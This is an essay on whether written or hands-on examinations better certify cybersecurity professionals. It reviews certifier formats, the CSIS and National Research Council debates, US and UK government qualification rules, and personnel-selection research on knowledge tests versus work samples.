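CREST gave up some realism in 2024 when it moved the practical into ordinary test centres. Candidates used to bring their own laptops and tools, but now they use a machine that CREST provides, and the practical part is half an hour shorter. The machine has licensed copies of the scanner Nessus and the web testing tool Burp Suite, both of which professionals use every day, and CREST expects candidates to run such tools and interpret the results. OffSec bans Nessus and the paid version of Burp Suite because it wants to see what candidates can do without them.

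Hybrid examinations add live tasks to a mostly written test. *Real-World Scenarios Add Value to Cyber Security Certifications*, from the certifier GIAC, compares the two kinds of question. A multiple-choice question might ask which command displays the contents of a hidden file on Linux. In CyberLive, GIAC's hands-on format, the candidate gets a Linux computer and has to report what the hidden file contains.

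These tasks are short. GIAC's penetration testing examination, the GPEN, has 82 questions in three hours, a little over two minutes each on average, and a pass mark of 73%. In a demonstration of CyberLive, GIAC staff asked for the last five characters of a file's digital fingerprint and showed two ways to get them. Both earned full marks, because GIAC grades only the answer. The candidate knows from the question exactly what to look for, so such a task tests whether they can use a tool much more than whether they would have thought to use it. GIAC also offers examinations for specialists that consist entirely of more complex live tasks.

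CompTIA uses the term "performance-based questions" for both simulations and tasks on full virtual machines. Most of its examinations that have such questions, including Security+ and PenTest+, use simulations, which imitate a tool or a network but allow only some of the actions that the real one would. Only SecurityX, an advanced certification, also uses full virtual machines. CompTIA says candidates can take "all manner of incorrect steps" on these machines, including steps that a simulation would not allow.

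## What do security professionals say for and against each format?

*A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*, a 2010 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, is a much-quoted attack on security certification. Karen Evans, a former chief information officer of the US government, and Franklin Reeder wrote it for a commission that CSIS had set up to advise the Obama administration. They reported that the commission agreed that the existing certification regime was "not merely inadequate" and that it created "a dangerously false sense of security".

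Their first reason was that individuals and employers were spending scarce resources on credentials that did not "demonstrably improve" their ability to deal with security risks. Their second was that the credentials mostly showed that holders could document compliance with policies and laws, when the country needed people who could find weaknesses and stop attacks. Evans similarly told the trade publication SC Media that what students learned on government scholarships was "not necessarily what they need to apply on the job".

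The first reason depends on the word "demonstrably". Saying that nobody has shown a benefit is a weaker claim than saying there is none, and a practical examination would also have to demonstrate its benefit. The second reason, that the examinations test compliance, doesn't fit the CISSP well, because most of its current outline covers technical subjects. But the complaint is still fair in that CISSP candidates never have to stop an attack on a live system.

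Evans and Reeder wanted more rigorous certifications with "a tough educational and monitored practical component". They compared security to nineteenth-century medicine, a growing field full of self-taught practitioners, only some of whom knew what they were doing. The comparison suggests something longer than the practical examination their proposal seems to call for, because junior doctors work under supervision for years. Reeder later complained, in FedTech's *The Case for Professionalizing Cybersecurity* (2014), that early credentials relied on knowledge tests and "unmonitored experience". A one-day examination in which candidates break into machines while watched by webcam is monitored and practical, but it is only a small part of what a hospital would require of a doctor.

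### The replies

Hord Tipton, then ISC2's executive director, blamed people's misunderstanding of the CISSP. They think it makes its holder "expert in everything", he told Hoover (2010), in *Next In Cybersecurity Certifications*, "but we don't sell it that way". This is a fair defense of the examination, though employers' misunderstanding was partly understandable. Spidalieri, in *Professionalizing Cybersecurity*, described the available certifications as fragmented, competing and often confusing.

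Hoover also reported that several people behind the CSIS paper had founded a National Board of Information Security Examiners, which planned to use hands-on tests and simulated environments. Some observers saw a possible conflict of interest because the paper had recommended creating such a board.

In the mailing list post *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency and your right to cyber*, security researcher Michal Zalewski (2010) thought the criticism of certifications was probably right, but he found it bizarre that the cure was a certification programme run by the federal government. Dan Geer (2010), who sat on the commission, replied on the list that certification was coming "like it or not", and that he did not like it. He argued that demand for security experts exceeded supply, so the share of charlatans was rising just as legal liability was becoming serious. Zalewski answered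 that charlatans were no more common than before and that even fairly reputable certifications did little to produce skilled people. He thought the government struggled to get experts because of how it managed them.

Neither man offered figures, and they were partly talking about different things. Geer wanted to keep charlatans out, while Zalewski doubted that certificates create experts. An examination that charlatans can't pass could keep them out without creating experts.

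Richard Bejtlich, who had held the CISSP since 2001 and taught security courses, had objected before the paper came out. In TaoSecurity's *"Untrained" or Uncertified IT Workers Are Not the Primary Security Problem*, he called the plan a jobs programme for training and certification companies. He imagined a worker returning from a course with a list of urgent repairs and being told by the boss to paint a rock instead. Managers control the budgets, so Bejtlich wanted to train them first, partly by having testers attack their agencies and show them the results.

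If Bejtlich is right, a better examination would do little for an agency's security, whatever its format. A study that judged certified staff by how often their employer suffered a break-in would also partly measure the employer's managers.

One reader of the post had attended a CISSP course where about 19 of the 20 students were government contractors or members of the military. By the third day, a few were complaining that the instructor was teaching security instead of what they needed to pass. Another reader, Dave Funk, pointed out that the government's requirement had made a great many people study, which he considered a benefit even if the certificate didn't make them qualified.

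### The National Research Council's report

The Department of Homeland Security then paid for a national inquiry into whether security should become a formal profession, with entry standards like those of medicine or law. A National Research Council committee held three public workshops and reported in *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) that it "heard almost every imaginable point of view".

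*Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, the final chapter of a National Academies report, treated security as many occupations with different needs. The committee recommended formal requirements only for an occupation with stable, well-defined work and known deficiencies that the requirements could remedy, and only if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. It found wide agreement in just one case, digital forensics for use in court, where law and procedure define the work fairly narrowly.

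The committee warned of "false certainty" about who is best suited to a job. Some of the most effective security workers taught themselves, and an employer who insists on certificates may never interview them. The committee also worried that standards would be out of date by the time everyone agreed on them, and that people might stop learning once they had qualified.

These warnings also apply to practical examinations. A test machine built around last year's flaws becomes outdated much as a written question about them does. But the worry about self-taught workers is a stronger objection to the CISSP, which requires experience, than to the OSCP, which doesn't.

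The committee did not say in its report which format is better. Its instructions included performance-based measures, but it left out approaches to performance assessment because the subject had not come up at the workshops. It said the issue would deserve more attention later.

Reeder, who had reviewed a draft, wrote in FedTech that the conclusions surprised and dismayed him. He said people could have made the same argument for waiting about medicine in the early twentieth century, and that it was dangerous to wait for security to settle down. The comparison has limits, since security changes faster than the human body does. Reeder's practical advice was easier to accept. He told organisations at higher risk to insist on successful experience in the particular role, such as detecting intrusions, which fits the committee's view that security is not a single occupation.

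Practitioners split along similar lines in the comments on *Is Cybersecurity a Profession?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier's (2013) post about the report. Several welcomed the report as a defence of the self-taught. Matt Palmer called it wrong-headed, arguing that recruiters didn't know what to look for and managers didn't know whom to believe.

### The case for written examinations

The best-supported argument for written examinations is their breadth, because anyone can check it against the published outlines. Breadth matters most for managers, who may have to deal with contracts, data protection law and firewall failures. The National Academies committee stressed that attackers target people and organisations as well as machines, and that certifications focused on technical skill could exclude people with other skills that employers need. However, the skills it listed include teamwork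 and communication, which multiple-choice papers don't test either. Written examinations suit management roles better than the OSCP does, but they leave out much of what managers do.

The cost argument for written examinations is largely that many candidates share the same development work. CompTIA estimates that experts spend 5,000 hours developing an examination. If 20,000 people take it, that is 15 minutes of expert time per candidate, and a computer marks the answers. In a practical examination like the OSCP, every candidate needs a network of machines, a proctor and somebody to read the report. An OSCP candidate may also spend up to 47 hours and 45 minutes on the examination, compared with three hours for a CISSP candidate. But a certificate with a cheap examination can still be expensive if candidates pay for preparation courses. An article that Bejtlich quoted put the price of some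 courses at thousands of dollars per person.

Written examinations also make it easier to test everyone under the same conditions, which allows a fair comparison of candidates on whatever the test measures. CISSP candidates all sit the exam in a test centre, while OSCP candidates work from their own locations and rely on their own internet connections.

The most common complaint is that people can pass by preparing for the test instead of learning the subject. Vernon Ross, who worked on talent development at the defence company Lockheed Martin, told Hoover that some people are "really good at taking an exam". Clive Robinson, commenting under Schneier's post, wrote that week-long certification courses teach little more than how to pass. Another commenter, Linda, wrote that a colleague with no security background took a one-week class, came back certified and was promoted above her, although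 she had an advanced degree and years in a related job.

These stories show that some people cram for the test, or at least that people in the field believe they do. They can't show how often this happens, or whether someone who crammed does worse at work a year later.

### The case for practical examinations

A practical examination tests a candidate's ability to do the job more directly than a written one. If the job is breaking into machines, a candidate who has just broken into several has shown at least some ability to do it. Code42's *Why you DON'T need the OSCP to land a cybersecurity job*, written by someone who holds both the CISSP and the OSCP, calls the OSCP one of the best certifications and "a great proxy for real-world experience". That is one person's judgment, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since we can compare the tasks in the examination with those in the job.

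A practical exam is also harder to pass by memorising, if the candidate hasn't seen the machines before. t3lesph0re prepared with months of lab work and "hundreds of boxes" (practice machines). Even a candidate who only wants to pass ends up practising something close to the work, whereas a CISSP candidate with the same aim can practise answering questions.

The Code42 author doesn't think anyone needs the OSCP, though. Some companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their products, and researchers can get public credit for discovering new flaws. The author values these achievements well above certificates, and cites job advertisements from NCC Group, a security consultancy, and other companies that list such achievements as desirable. If a practical examination is good because it resembles the work, the work itself should be better evidence. But many good testers find their flaws in clients'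 systems and can't talk about them, and not every tester has the free time to look for flaws elsewhere.

Critics say examination machines are too much like puzzles. Candidates may learn to think about what the designer wanted, which doesn't help with a real network that nobody designed to be broken into. Nobody in this debate has shown how much skill at such puzzles carries over to clients' systems, and practitioners argue from their own experience of both.

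The objection about luck is easier to test. Suppose there are ten common techniques, a candidate knows eight of them, and each of three machines requires a different one, picked at random. The chance that the candidate knows all three is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%, so the candidate will get stuck on at least one machine more than half the time. On a written paper with 100 questions spread evenly over the ten techniques, the same candidate would score about 80 every time. The example exaggerates the problem, because real candidates can look things up and work out techniques they haven't seen before, but any examination with only a few tasks has this problem to some degree.

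The OSCP also requires a day and a night, which some people can't give up. A single parent, or someone whose illness makes a night without sleep dangerous, may be a good penetration tester and still find the exam almost impossible to take. t3lesph0re describes the need to stay calm when nothing is working at 3 a.m., but many of these people will never reach that point in the exam. The barrier follows from the rules, but I know of no figures on how many people it keeps out.

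 Practical testing doesn't have to mean a night without sleep, as CREST's and TCM Security's examinations show.

### What the US Department of Defense chose

Governments had to choose while this argument was still going on, and the Department of Defense started with certificates. Its manual 8570.01-M, issued in 2005 under Directive 8570, sorted security staff into broad categories and listed the certificates that qualified them at each level. According to JAKSecurity's *DoD Cert Requirements*, a practitioner's guide to the rules, Security+ was enough for a technician at the second of three levels, and the CISSP was one of four options for a manager at the third.

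An anonymous commenter under Bejtlich's post, who claimed to have helped develop the scheme, said it was created because too many former "runway-lightbulb-changers" were trying to move into security with no experience. According to the commenter, the developers meant the certificate to go with a period of growing into the job.

The 8140 series, whose qualification manual replaced 8570.01-M in February 2023, requires that period. DoD (2024) described the change as a move from compliance to "the demonstration of capability", which is close to what Evans and Reeder had asked for. The department kept certificates as one way to meet the foundational requirement and added the resident qualification, which people earn on the job, rather than replacing written examinations with practical ones.

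The DoD manual gives military and civilian staff nine months to meet the foundational requirement and twelve to meet the resident one. Anyone who misses a deadline without a waiver must stop doing the work. The resident requirement includes a period of supervised work where applicable, and units may also use hands-on tests in simulated environments. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a briefing by the official responsible for developing the cyber workforce, describes the foundational requirement as a demonstration of knowledge and the resident requirement as a demonstration of capability.

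Written examinations still have a large place in the foundational part. In JAKSecurity's copy of the department's table, Security+ counts towards 20 work roles and the CISSP towards 11, always at the advanced level. The practical version of the CEH counts towards three, and the OSCP doesn't appear. The department may never have considered the OSCP, because somebody has to nominate a certification first.

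The newer part of the system, resident qualification, is also the less developed. According to Isnor's March 2026 briefing, the department was collecting this data only for its cybersecurity roles, as a yes or no, and had not yet decided what to measure in 2027. These reports count the people who have qualified, so they can't show whether qualified people do better work.

Contractors don't need the resident qualification unless their contract requires it. JAKSecurity notes that the standard contract clause still named the old 8570 manual after a revision in November 2025. Isnor reports that the department has cancelled the pending rule change on the subject. A contractor may therefore still qualify with a certificate alone, while a civil servant doing the same work must also show a supervisor that they can do it.

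Hands-on certificates are gaining some acceptance. In June 2026 the training company Hack The Box announced, in *HTB Defensive Operations Analyst Certificate Approved Under DoW 8140*, that the US Department of War had approved its practical certificate for three cyber defence roles. The announcement is marketing, but the approval itself suggests that the department will accept hands-on certificates as evidence of skill.

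### What the British government chose

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves companies to carry out penetration tests on sensitive government systems under its CHECK scheme. CREST says the scheme had always required testers to pass specific exams, set by CREST, The Cyber Scheme and, formerly, Tigerscheme. The exams included practical work, but even The Cyber Scheme told candidates that a pass "merely demonstrates technical competence".

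In November 2024, the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* replaced the approved examinations with professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders need the title of Principal or higher, and team members need Practitioner or higher. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*, leaders had until the end of March 2025 to get their titles, and existing members had until the end of March 2026.

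The practical examinations are still used. CREST says that for team leaders they cover most of the technical requirements for the title, and that assessors judge non-technical competences separately. Title holders must also keep a valid technical certificate and pass a recognised examination every three years, according to CREST's guidance on the scheme. To lead a CHECK team, a candidate must therefore still be able to hack, but must now also show that they can deal with clients.

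The NCSC also looks at testers' work. According to The Cyber Scheme, a company applying to join the CHECK scheme must submit two recent penetration test reports written by its proposed team leader. Cradduck (2025) warns other testers in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* that companies should expect frequent and detailed reviews of their reports once they have joined.

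## Do knowledge tests or work samples better predict job performance in general?

Security professionals have argued about written and practical examinations mostly from their own experience. Personnel psychologists have data on the same two formats, which they call job knowledge tests and work sample tests. They test workers and compare their scores with a measure of their job performance. The workers in the studies cited here include clerks, mechanics, soldiers and sailors, but no security professionals.

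### Two rankings

For more than twenty years, the usual reference was Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing workers. It was based on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many separate studies. Work samples had the highest validity coefficient of the 19, at 0.54, and job knowledge tests had 0.48.

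*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lowered both figures and reversed their order. The last column below gives the average correlation in the studies it used, before any statistical correction. The table also includes tests of general cognitive ability, such as reasoning and arithmetic tests, for comparison.

| Type of test | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Before correction |
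|---|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

A bet makes these numbers easier to picture. Suppose we pick two workers at random and bet that the one with the higher test score does the better work. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the validity coefficient and the angle is in radians. On the old figures, we would win 68% of the time with a work sample and 66% with a knowledge test. On the new ones, we would win 61% and 63% of the time. Either test is clearly better than tossing a coin, and in both rankings the choice between them changes the odds by about two percentage points.

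### Correcting for the people nobody hired

Researchers usually correct the raw correlations in two ways. The first correction is for error in the measure of job performance. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and this noise weakens any correlation between ratings and test scores. Sackett and colleagues generally assumed a reliability of 0.60 for ratings. Dividing the raw correlation for knowledge tests, 0.31, by the square root of 0.60 gives a corrected correlation of 0.40.

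The second correction deals with range restriction. Imagine that a firm tests 200 applicants and hires the 100 with the highest scores. A year later, it can compare scores with performance only among those 100. The low scorers, many of whom would have done badly, are missing, so the test looks less useful than it was. The standard correction is

r' = Ur/√(1 + (U² − 1)r²)

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and r' is the estimate for all applicants. U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If r is 0.25 and U is 1.5, the top of the fraction is 0.375 and the bottom is √(1 + 1.25 × 0.0625), or about 1.04, so r' is about 0.36. If U is 1, r' equals r.

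Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to the values of U that researchers have used in it. Calculating U requires knowing how widely the applicants' scores varied, but about 80% of studies are concurrent, meaning that researchers gave the test to people who already had the job. The employer had chosen those people in some other way, perhaps by interview, and an interview removes people who would score low on the test only to the extent that they also interview badly.

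The next table shows how much this matters when an employer hires half its applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculated the spreads for a test without measurement error, and the last column applies the formula to a correlation of 0.25.

| How the employer chose | Remaining spread of test scores | U | 0.25 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the test itself | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| By a method that correlates 0.8 with the test | 0.77 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
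| By a method that correlates 0.5 with the test | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.27 |
| By a method that correlates 0.3 with the test | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.26 |

Different selection methods rarely correlate above 0.5 with each other, so most concurrent studies need almost no correction for range restriction. But reviewers had taken large values of U from the few studies that followed applicants and applied them to all the others.

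The best-known corrected figure is the correlation of 0.51 between cognitive ability and job performance. Hunter started from an average correlation of 0.28, raised it to 0.36 to correct for errors in the performance ratings, and then to 0.51 to correct for range restriction. The second correction depends on U, the standard deviation of applicants' test scores divided by that of employees' scores. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he used the standard deviation for employees pooled from many different jobs, and his U was 1.5. A later set of 264 studies of the same test gave a U of only 1.06.

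Some reviewers have estimated U from the share of applicants an employer hires, which works only if the employer selects on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this method against admissions data from 174 American colleges, which admitted an average of 62% of applicants. Admitting that share by SAT score alone would give a U of 1.54, but the actual U was 1.2 because colleges also consider other things.

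The correction is justified when an employer used the test to choose people and somebody recorded the spread of scores before and after selection. It may also be needed in a concurrent study if the employer had used a very similar test. Otherwise SIOP, the American society for industrial and organizational psychologists, advises "when in doubt, don't correct". An uncorrected figure may be slightly too low, but Sackett and colleagues consider that a smaller mistake than making it far too high.

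### Why knowledge tests moved ahead

Range restriction explains most of the fall in the validity estimate for cognitive ability, but knowledge tests overtook work samples because Sackett and colleagues used different studies.

Schmidt and Hunter took their figure for work samples from a 1974 review and their figure for knowledge tests from a 1972 report on jobs in the petroleum industry. Sackett and colleagues replaced the work-sample figure with one from a 2005 meta-analysis by Roth and others, which covered 54 studies and 10,469 people. For knowledge tests, they used 59 studies, covering 3,965 people, from a 1993 meta-analysis by Dye and others.

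Dye's team made a large correction for range restriction, assuming that employers had hired the top half of applicants by test score, and got a validity of 0.62 for knowledge tests. Sackett and colleagues removed the correction because nothing supported that assumption. If they had kept it, knowledge tests would have exceeded work samples in validity by 0.29 instead of 0.07, so removing it made the reversal smaller.

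Dye's team also found that knowledge tests predict performance better when they are written for the job. Some of the 164 studies they collected used tests with little connection to the job, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. The average raw correlation was 0.22 across all 164 studies, compared with 0.31 in the 59 that used a test written for the job. The 0.40 in the new ranking therefore applies only to job-specific tests. A firm that hires penetration testers by their knowledge of security management can't assume that its test predicts performance as well.

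### How much the new order means

The two averages come from different people in different jobs. If the knowledge tests happened to cover jobs where performance is easier to predict, their average could be higher even if work samples were the better predictor in any given job.

The people in these studies also differ from job applicants. All but one of the 54 work sample studies tested current employees. Dye's team didn't report how many of their studies did. Employees have less reason than applicants to try hard, because they can't lose their jobs over the test, and they have had time to learn things at work that an applicant may not know yet.

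The gap between the two tests also depends partly on the assumed reliability of the ratings, meaning how often supervisors agree. If Sackett and colleagues had used 0.52, another common estimate, instead of 0.60, their figure for knowledge tests would have risen to 0.43. The figure for work samples would have stayed at 0.33, because Roth's team had estimated reliability separately.

Validity also varies widely from study to study. After allowing for chance and measurement error, Sackett and colleagues estimated that validity has a standard deviation of 0.13 for knowledge tests and 0.09 for work samples. If validities follow a bell curve, the middle 80% would fall between 0.23 and 0.57 for knowledge tests and between about 0.21 and 0.45 for work samples. If we drew one study of each kind at random, the work sample would have the higher validity about one time in three.

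A later article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), discusses possible sources of this variation. Some employers design their tests carefully and others take shortcuts. Studies also define good performance differently, and many don't report what the supervisors were rating. An employer with a well-made work sample and a carelessly made knowledge test should therefore ignore the averages and use the work sample.

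A more robust finding is that tests tied to a particular job predict performance better than general ones. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.42, followed by job knowledge tests. The estimate for cognitive ability has since fallen further, to 0.23 in a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century. Years of job experience had almost no correlation with performance, at 0.07. This weakens the case for requiring years of work, as certifiers like ISC2 do, although a low correlation across all lengths of service doesn't mean that a beginner is as good as someone with five years of experience.

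### The problem of choosing a criterion

Most of these studies used supervisors' ratings to measure job performance, and how well a test appears to predict performance is limited by how good that measure is. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes how American psychologists spent decades refining their tests while giving little attention to the performance the tests were meant to predict. They mostly measured performance with whatever was convenient, such as training grades and ratings. One critic complained in 1965 that they had concentrated on measures that were "predictable rather than appropriate".

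A measure of job performance, like a test, can leave out something important or pick up something irrelevant. A supervisor who never sees a technician's repairs may rate punctuality instead.

Cucina and Hayes (2023) defended tests of cognitive ability in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, a reply to Sackett and colleagues. Their central argument was that supervisors' ratings may not reflect what employees know about their jobs. In older data that Hunter had collected, ability tests had a validity of 0.27 for predicting supervisors' ratings and 0.49 for predicting scores on hands-on tests of the job. They also cited a meta-analysis in which ability tests predicted performance in work simulations much better than they predicted ratings.

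Cucina and Hayes cite a study of nearly 15,000 people in which reasoning tests predicted how accurately people shot a handgun at a stationary target. The validity was 0.27, higher than the latest estimate for overall job performance. They doubt that reasoning matters more for aiming a pistol than for doing a whole job, and attribute the lower estimate to the ratings used to measure job performance.

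Sackett and colleagues had already explained why they were wary of using hands-on tests as a criterion. A soldier who repairs a radio while an observer ticks off each step will probably make a full effort throughout the test. That is maximum performance, whereas employers usually care more about typical performance, which also depends on how hard people work when nobody is watching. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the soldiers made a full effort, since researchers often tell participants that the results won't affect them. The distinction still matters for practical examinations, because an OSCP pass shows what somebody could do in one day of intense effort, while clients pay for their everyday work.

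The dispute over ability tests doesn't settle whether knowledge tests or work samples are better predictors, but it shows how the choice of criterion could decide the answer. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), researchers build a work sample in the same way whether they use it to predict performance or to measure it. If the criterion is a work sample, a second work sample has a built-in advantage as a predictor, because people who are good at doing tasks while being watched will do well on both. A knowledge test has a similar advantage when the criterion is a grade from a training course with written tests. Ratings don't favour either format so obviously, which is a reason to keep using them despite their faults.

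Other replies concerned the statistics. Cucina and Hayes pointed to a review of clerical jobs in which ability tests had an average raw correlation of 0.23 in studies that followed applicants and 0.21 in studies of current employees. If range restriction were much worse in the studies that followed applicants, their correlations should have been lower. This is a fair objection, though the two kinds of study also differ in other ways, such as how hard people try. Oh, Le and Roth, whose critique Sackett and colleagues discuss, identified conditions under which range restriction does matter among current employees. Sackett and colleagues agreed that this can happen, but found it implausible that the studies they had reviewed typically met those conditions.

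### Soldiers who took both tests

In the Job Performance Measurement project of the 1980s, the US armed services gave the same people written and hands-on tests of the same jobs. A National Research Council committee reviewed the project in a 1991 report.

The services select and assign recruits partly by a written aptitude test. They had traditionally judged that test by how well it predicted training grades, which came largely from written tests. The project was meant to find out how people performed in their jobs and, if possible, to base enlistment standards on the results. It used hands-on tests as the benchmark and also collected cheaper measures, including written job knowledge tests and ratings, to see whether any could replace the hands-on tests.

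In the hands-on test for Marine riflemen, twelve basic areas, such as land navigation, first aid and communications, made up 60% of the score, live firing 25%, and more advanced tasks 15%. Land navigation scores had a correlation of 0.51 with a measure of general aptitude, but live firing scores had a correlation of only 0.13. Changing the weights could therefore have made the aptitude test look like a better or worse predictor of performance. Even in a hands-on test, the weights depend on someone's opinion about which parts of the job matter most.

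The next table gives correlations with the hands-on score for nine Army jobs. The training test covered only what soldiers had learned in class, while the job knowledge test could also cover what they had picked up on the job.

| Army job | Job knowledge test | Training test | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Cannon crewman | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Tank crewman | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
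| Radio teletype operator | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Vehicle and generator mechanic | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Motor transport operator | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Administrative specialist | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Medical specialist | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Military police | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The correlations between the written and hands-on tests ranged from 0.49 to 0.61 in four Marine Corps infantry jobs and from 0.39 to 0.54 in three Navy jobs. The average of all 16 figures is 0.47. At that correlation, of two people, the one with the higher written score would also do better on the hands-on test about two times in three.

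The written tests did best among administrative specialists and Marine machine gunners, and worst among mechanics. The result for administrative specialists isn't surprising, because clerical work is a lot like a written test. Penetration testing is hard to place, because testers work at a keyboard but spend much of their time looking for flaws that nobody has pointed out to them.

In every Army job, scores on the knowledge test tracked scores on the hands-on test more closely than the ratings did. This supports Cucina and Hayes's doubts about ratings, at least as a measure of whether people can do the tasks. But the committee noted that ratings may also reflect effort, leadership and discipline, which the services cared about and the hands-on tests didn't cover.

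The training test did worse than the job knowledge test in seven of the nine jobs, sometimes by a lot. For certification, this suggests that knowledge from a course is weaker evidence of practical skill than knowledge that includes what people learn at work. If candidates can memorise the answers, a written examination doesn't show which kind of knowledge they have.

The Air Force tried a format between a knowledge test and a work sample, in which interviewers asked people to explain how they would carry out a task, sometimes with the equipment in front of them. Interview scores correlated at 0.54 to 0.81 with scores on the hands-on tests, and the correlation was highest for air traffic controllers. The live presentation in TCM Security's examination is somewhat similar, though candidates explain an attack they have already carried out.

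Raw correlations understate the link between job knowledge and hands-on performance because both tests contain measurement error. In one example, for Navy engine-room machinists, the committee corrected a raw correlation of 0.43 using a reliability of 0.72 for the hands-on test and an assumed 0.85 for the written one, which gave 0.43/√(0.72 × 0.85), or 0.55. Hunter had estimated the correlation at up to 0.80, but only by also correcting for range restriction, and the committee warned that his adjustments depended on "strong assumptions". It concluded that the two kinds of test are related but not interchangeable.

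### How ability becomes performance

In a 1983 analysis, Hunter argued that written tests predict job performance so well because cognitive ability affects performance largely through job knowledge. People who reason well learn a job faster, and that knowledge makes them better at it.

He tested this with a path model, a diagram in which arrows stand for assumed causes. One arrow runs from ability to knowledge, another from knowledge to performance, and a third directly from ability to performance. Researchers estimate the strength of each arrow from the correlations between the variables.

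We can see how this works with some invented numbers. Suppose ability correlates 0.5 with knowledge and 0.35 with performance, and knowledge correlates 0.6 with performance. The strengths of the two arrows that end at performance are

knowledge to performance: (0.6 − 0.35 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.57

ability directly to performance: (0.35 − 0.6 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.07

The effect of ability through knowledge is 0.5 × 0.57, or 0.28. Adding the direct effect of 0.07 gives the full correlation of 0.35, so about four fifths of the effect of ability passes through knowledge. The invented figure of 0.5 for the correlation between ability and knowledge is realistic. Cucina and Hayes calculated an average of 0.50 from Hunter's data on 3,372 people. They concluded that an employer who replaces an ability test with a knowledge test is still testing ability without realising it.

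If Hunter was right, a good knowledge test measures what a person has learned and, indirectly, how quickly they learn. This would help explain why such tests compare well with work samples as predictors of job performance, even though they involve no hands-on work.

But the model's causal direction is an assumption that correlations can't confirm. Practice could produce the same correlations, because someone who repairs radios for a year gets better both at repairing them and at answering questions about them. Knowledge and performance would then rise together even if knowledge contributed little to performance. Studies of experienced workers can't easily separate the two explanations.

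## What evidence is there from security work itself?

No published study appears to have compared CISSP and OSCP holders on measured job performance. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020), by a team building its own tests of security concepts, lists both exams along with Security+, the CEH and several other exams. The team was "unaware of any scientific study" of the properties of any of them.

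Such a study would be awkward to run. Certificate holders have no scores to compare, so a researcher who recruits them can't tell the best from those who barely passed, and the people who failed are hard to find. An employer would also have to supply a fair measure of everyone's work.

Surveys provide some evidence. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 1,533 professionals in six countries who each held at least one certification not tied to a vendor's products. Many said that certification had improved their job performance. But the survey didn't measure their work or include people without certificates, and people who have paid for an examination and studied for months have some motive to believe it helped.

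More job advertisements mentioned the CISSP than the OSCP on two job sites. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) counted 907 advertisements mentioning the CISSP and 94 mentioning the OSCP on Dice, an American site, and 270 and 89 on Seek, an Australian one. The CISSP suits a much wider range of jobs, so these counts don't show that CISSP holders do better work than OSCP holders, or even that employers think they do.

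### The military's written test

The best validity study of written questions in this field comes from the US armed services. Their Cyber Test, a short multiple-choice test for people who want to enlist, covers networking, computer operations, security and programming. *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test for Military Enlisted Technical Training* (Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers gave an early version to trainees at the start of eight technical courses, six in the Air Force and two in the Navy, and then compared the scores of 1,127 trainees with their final grades.

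The Cyber Test's correlation averaged 0.37, ranging from 0.15 in a course on network intelligence analysis to 0.46 in one on running computer systems. The services' general aptitude score, which combines verbal and mathematical tests, averaged slightly higher, at 0.41, and an older test of electronics knowledge averaged only 0.22. Correcting for range restriction raises the averages to 0.64 for the Cyber Test and 0.73 for general aptitude. This correction is better justified than most because the services had selected these trainees partly by aptitude score.

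Adding the Cyber Test to the aptitude score improved the prediction of grades only slightly. The correlation with grades rose by an average of 0.05 before correction and 0.02 after. Trippe and colleagues argue that even small gains are worth having when an organisation tests so many people.

The Navy then redesigned its course for specialists in network intelligence, and researchers tested another 118 trainees, of whom 76 graduated. Scores on the test correlated at 0.39 with the graduates' grades, and at 0.46 when the researchers included the marks that the other 42 had earned before they left.

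Why the test works may matter as much as how well it works. Trippe and colleagues describe such tests as indirect measures of interest and motivation as well as aptitude and skill, and say they are not meant to certify anyone at a particular level. In an early trial, recruits who said they had built or repaired computers tended to know more of the answers. Someone who does that as a hobby will probably also work harder on a computing course. A language model can know the answers without having the hobby, so this part of the prediction would not carry over to it.

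A later Army study, *Validation of the Information/Communications Technology Literacy Test* (Trippe, Jose and colleagues, 2016), included ratings of job performance as well as grades. It used the same test under its earlier name. In their first week, 1,805 trainees for one computing job and 314 for another took the test, and fellow trainees rated them near the end of training. In the larger group, people with higher scores got better ratings and better grades, and were more likely to graduate without failing anything. In the smaller group, scores were significantly related to grades and to how well trainees felt they fitted the job.

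Those relations were statistically significant, but with 1,805 people even a correlation of 0.05 would be, so significance doesn't show that they were large. The raters had also seen each other only in training, so their opinions are not equivalent to a supervisor's after a year of real work.

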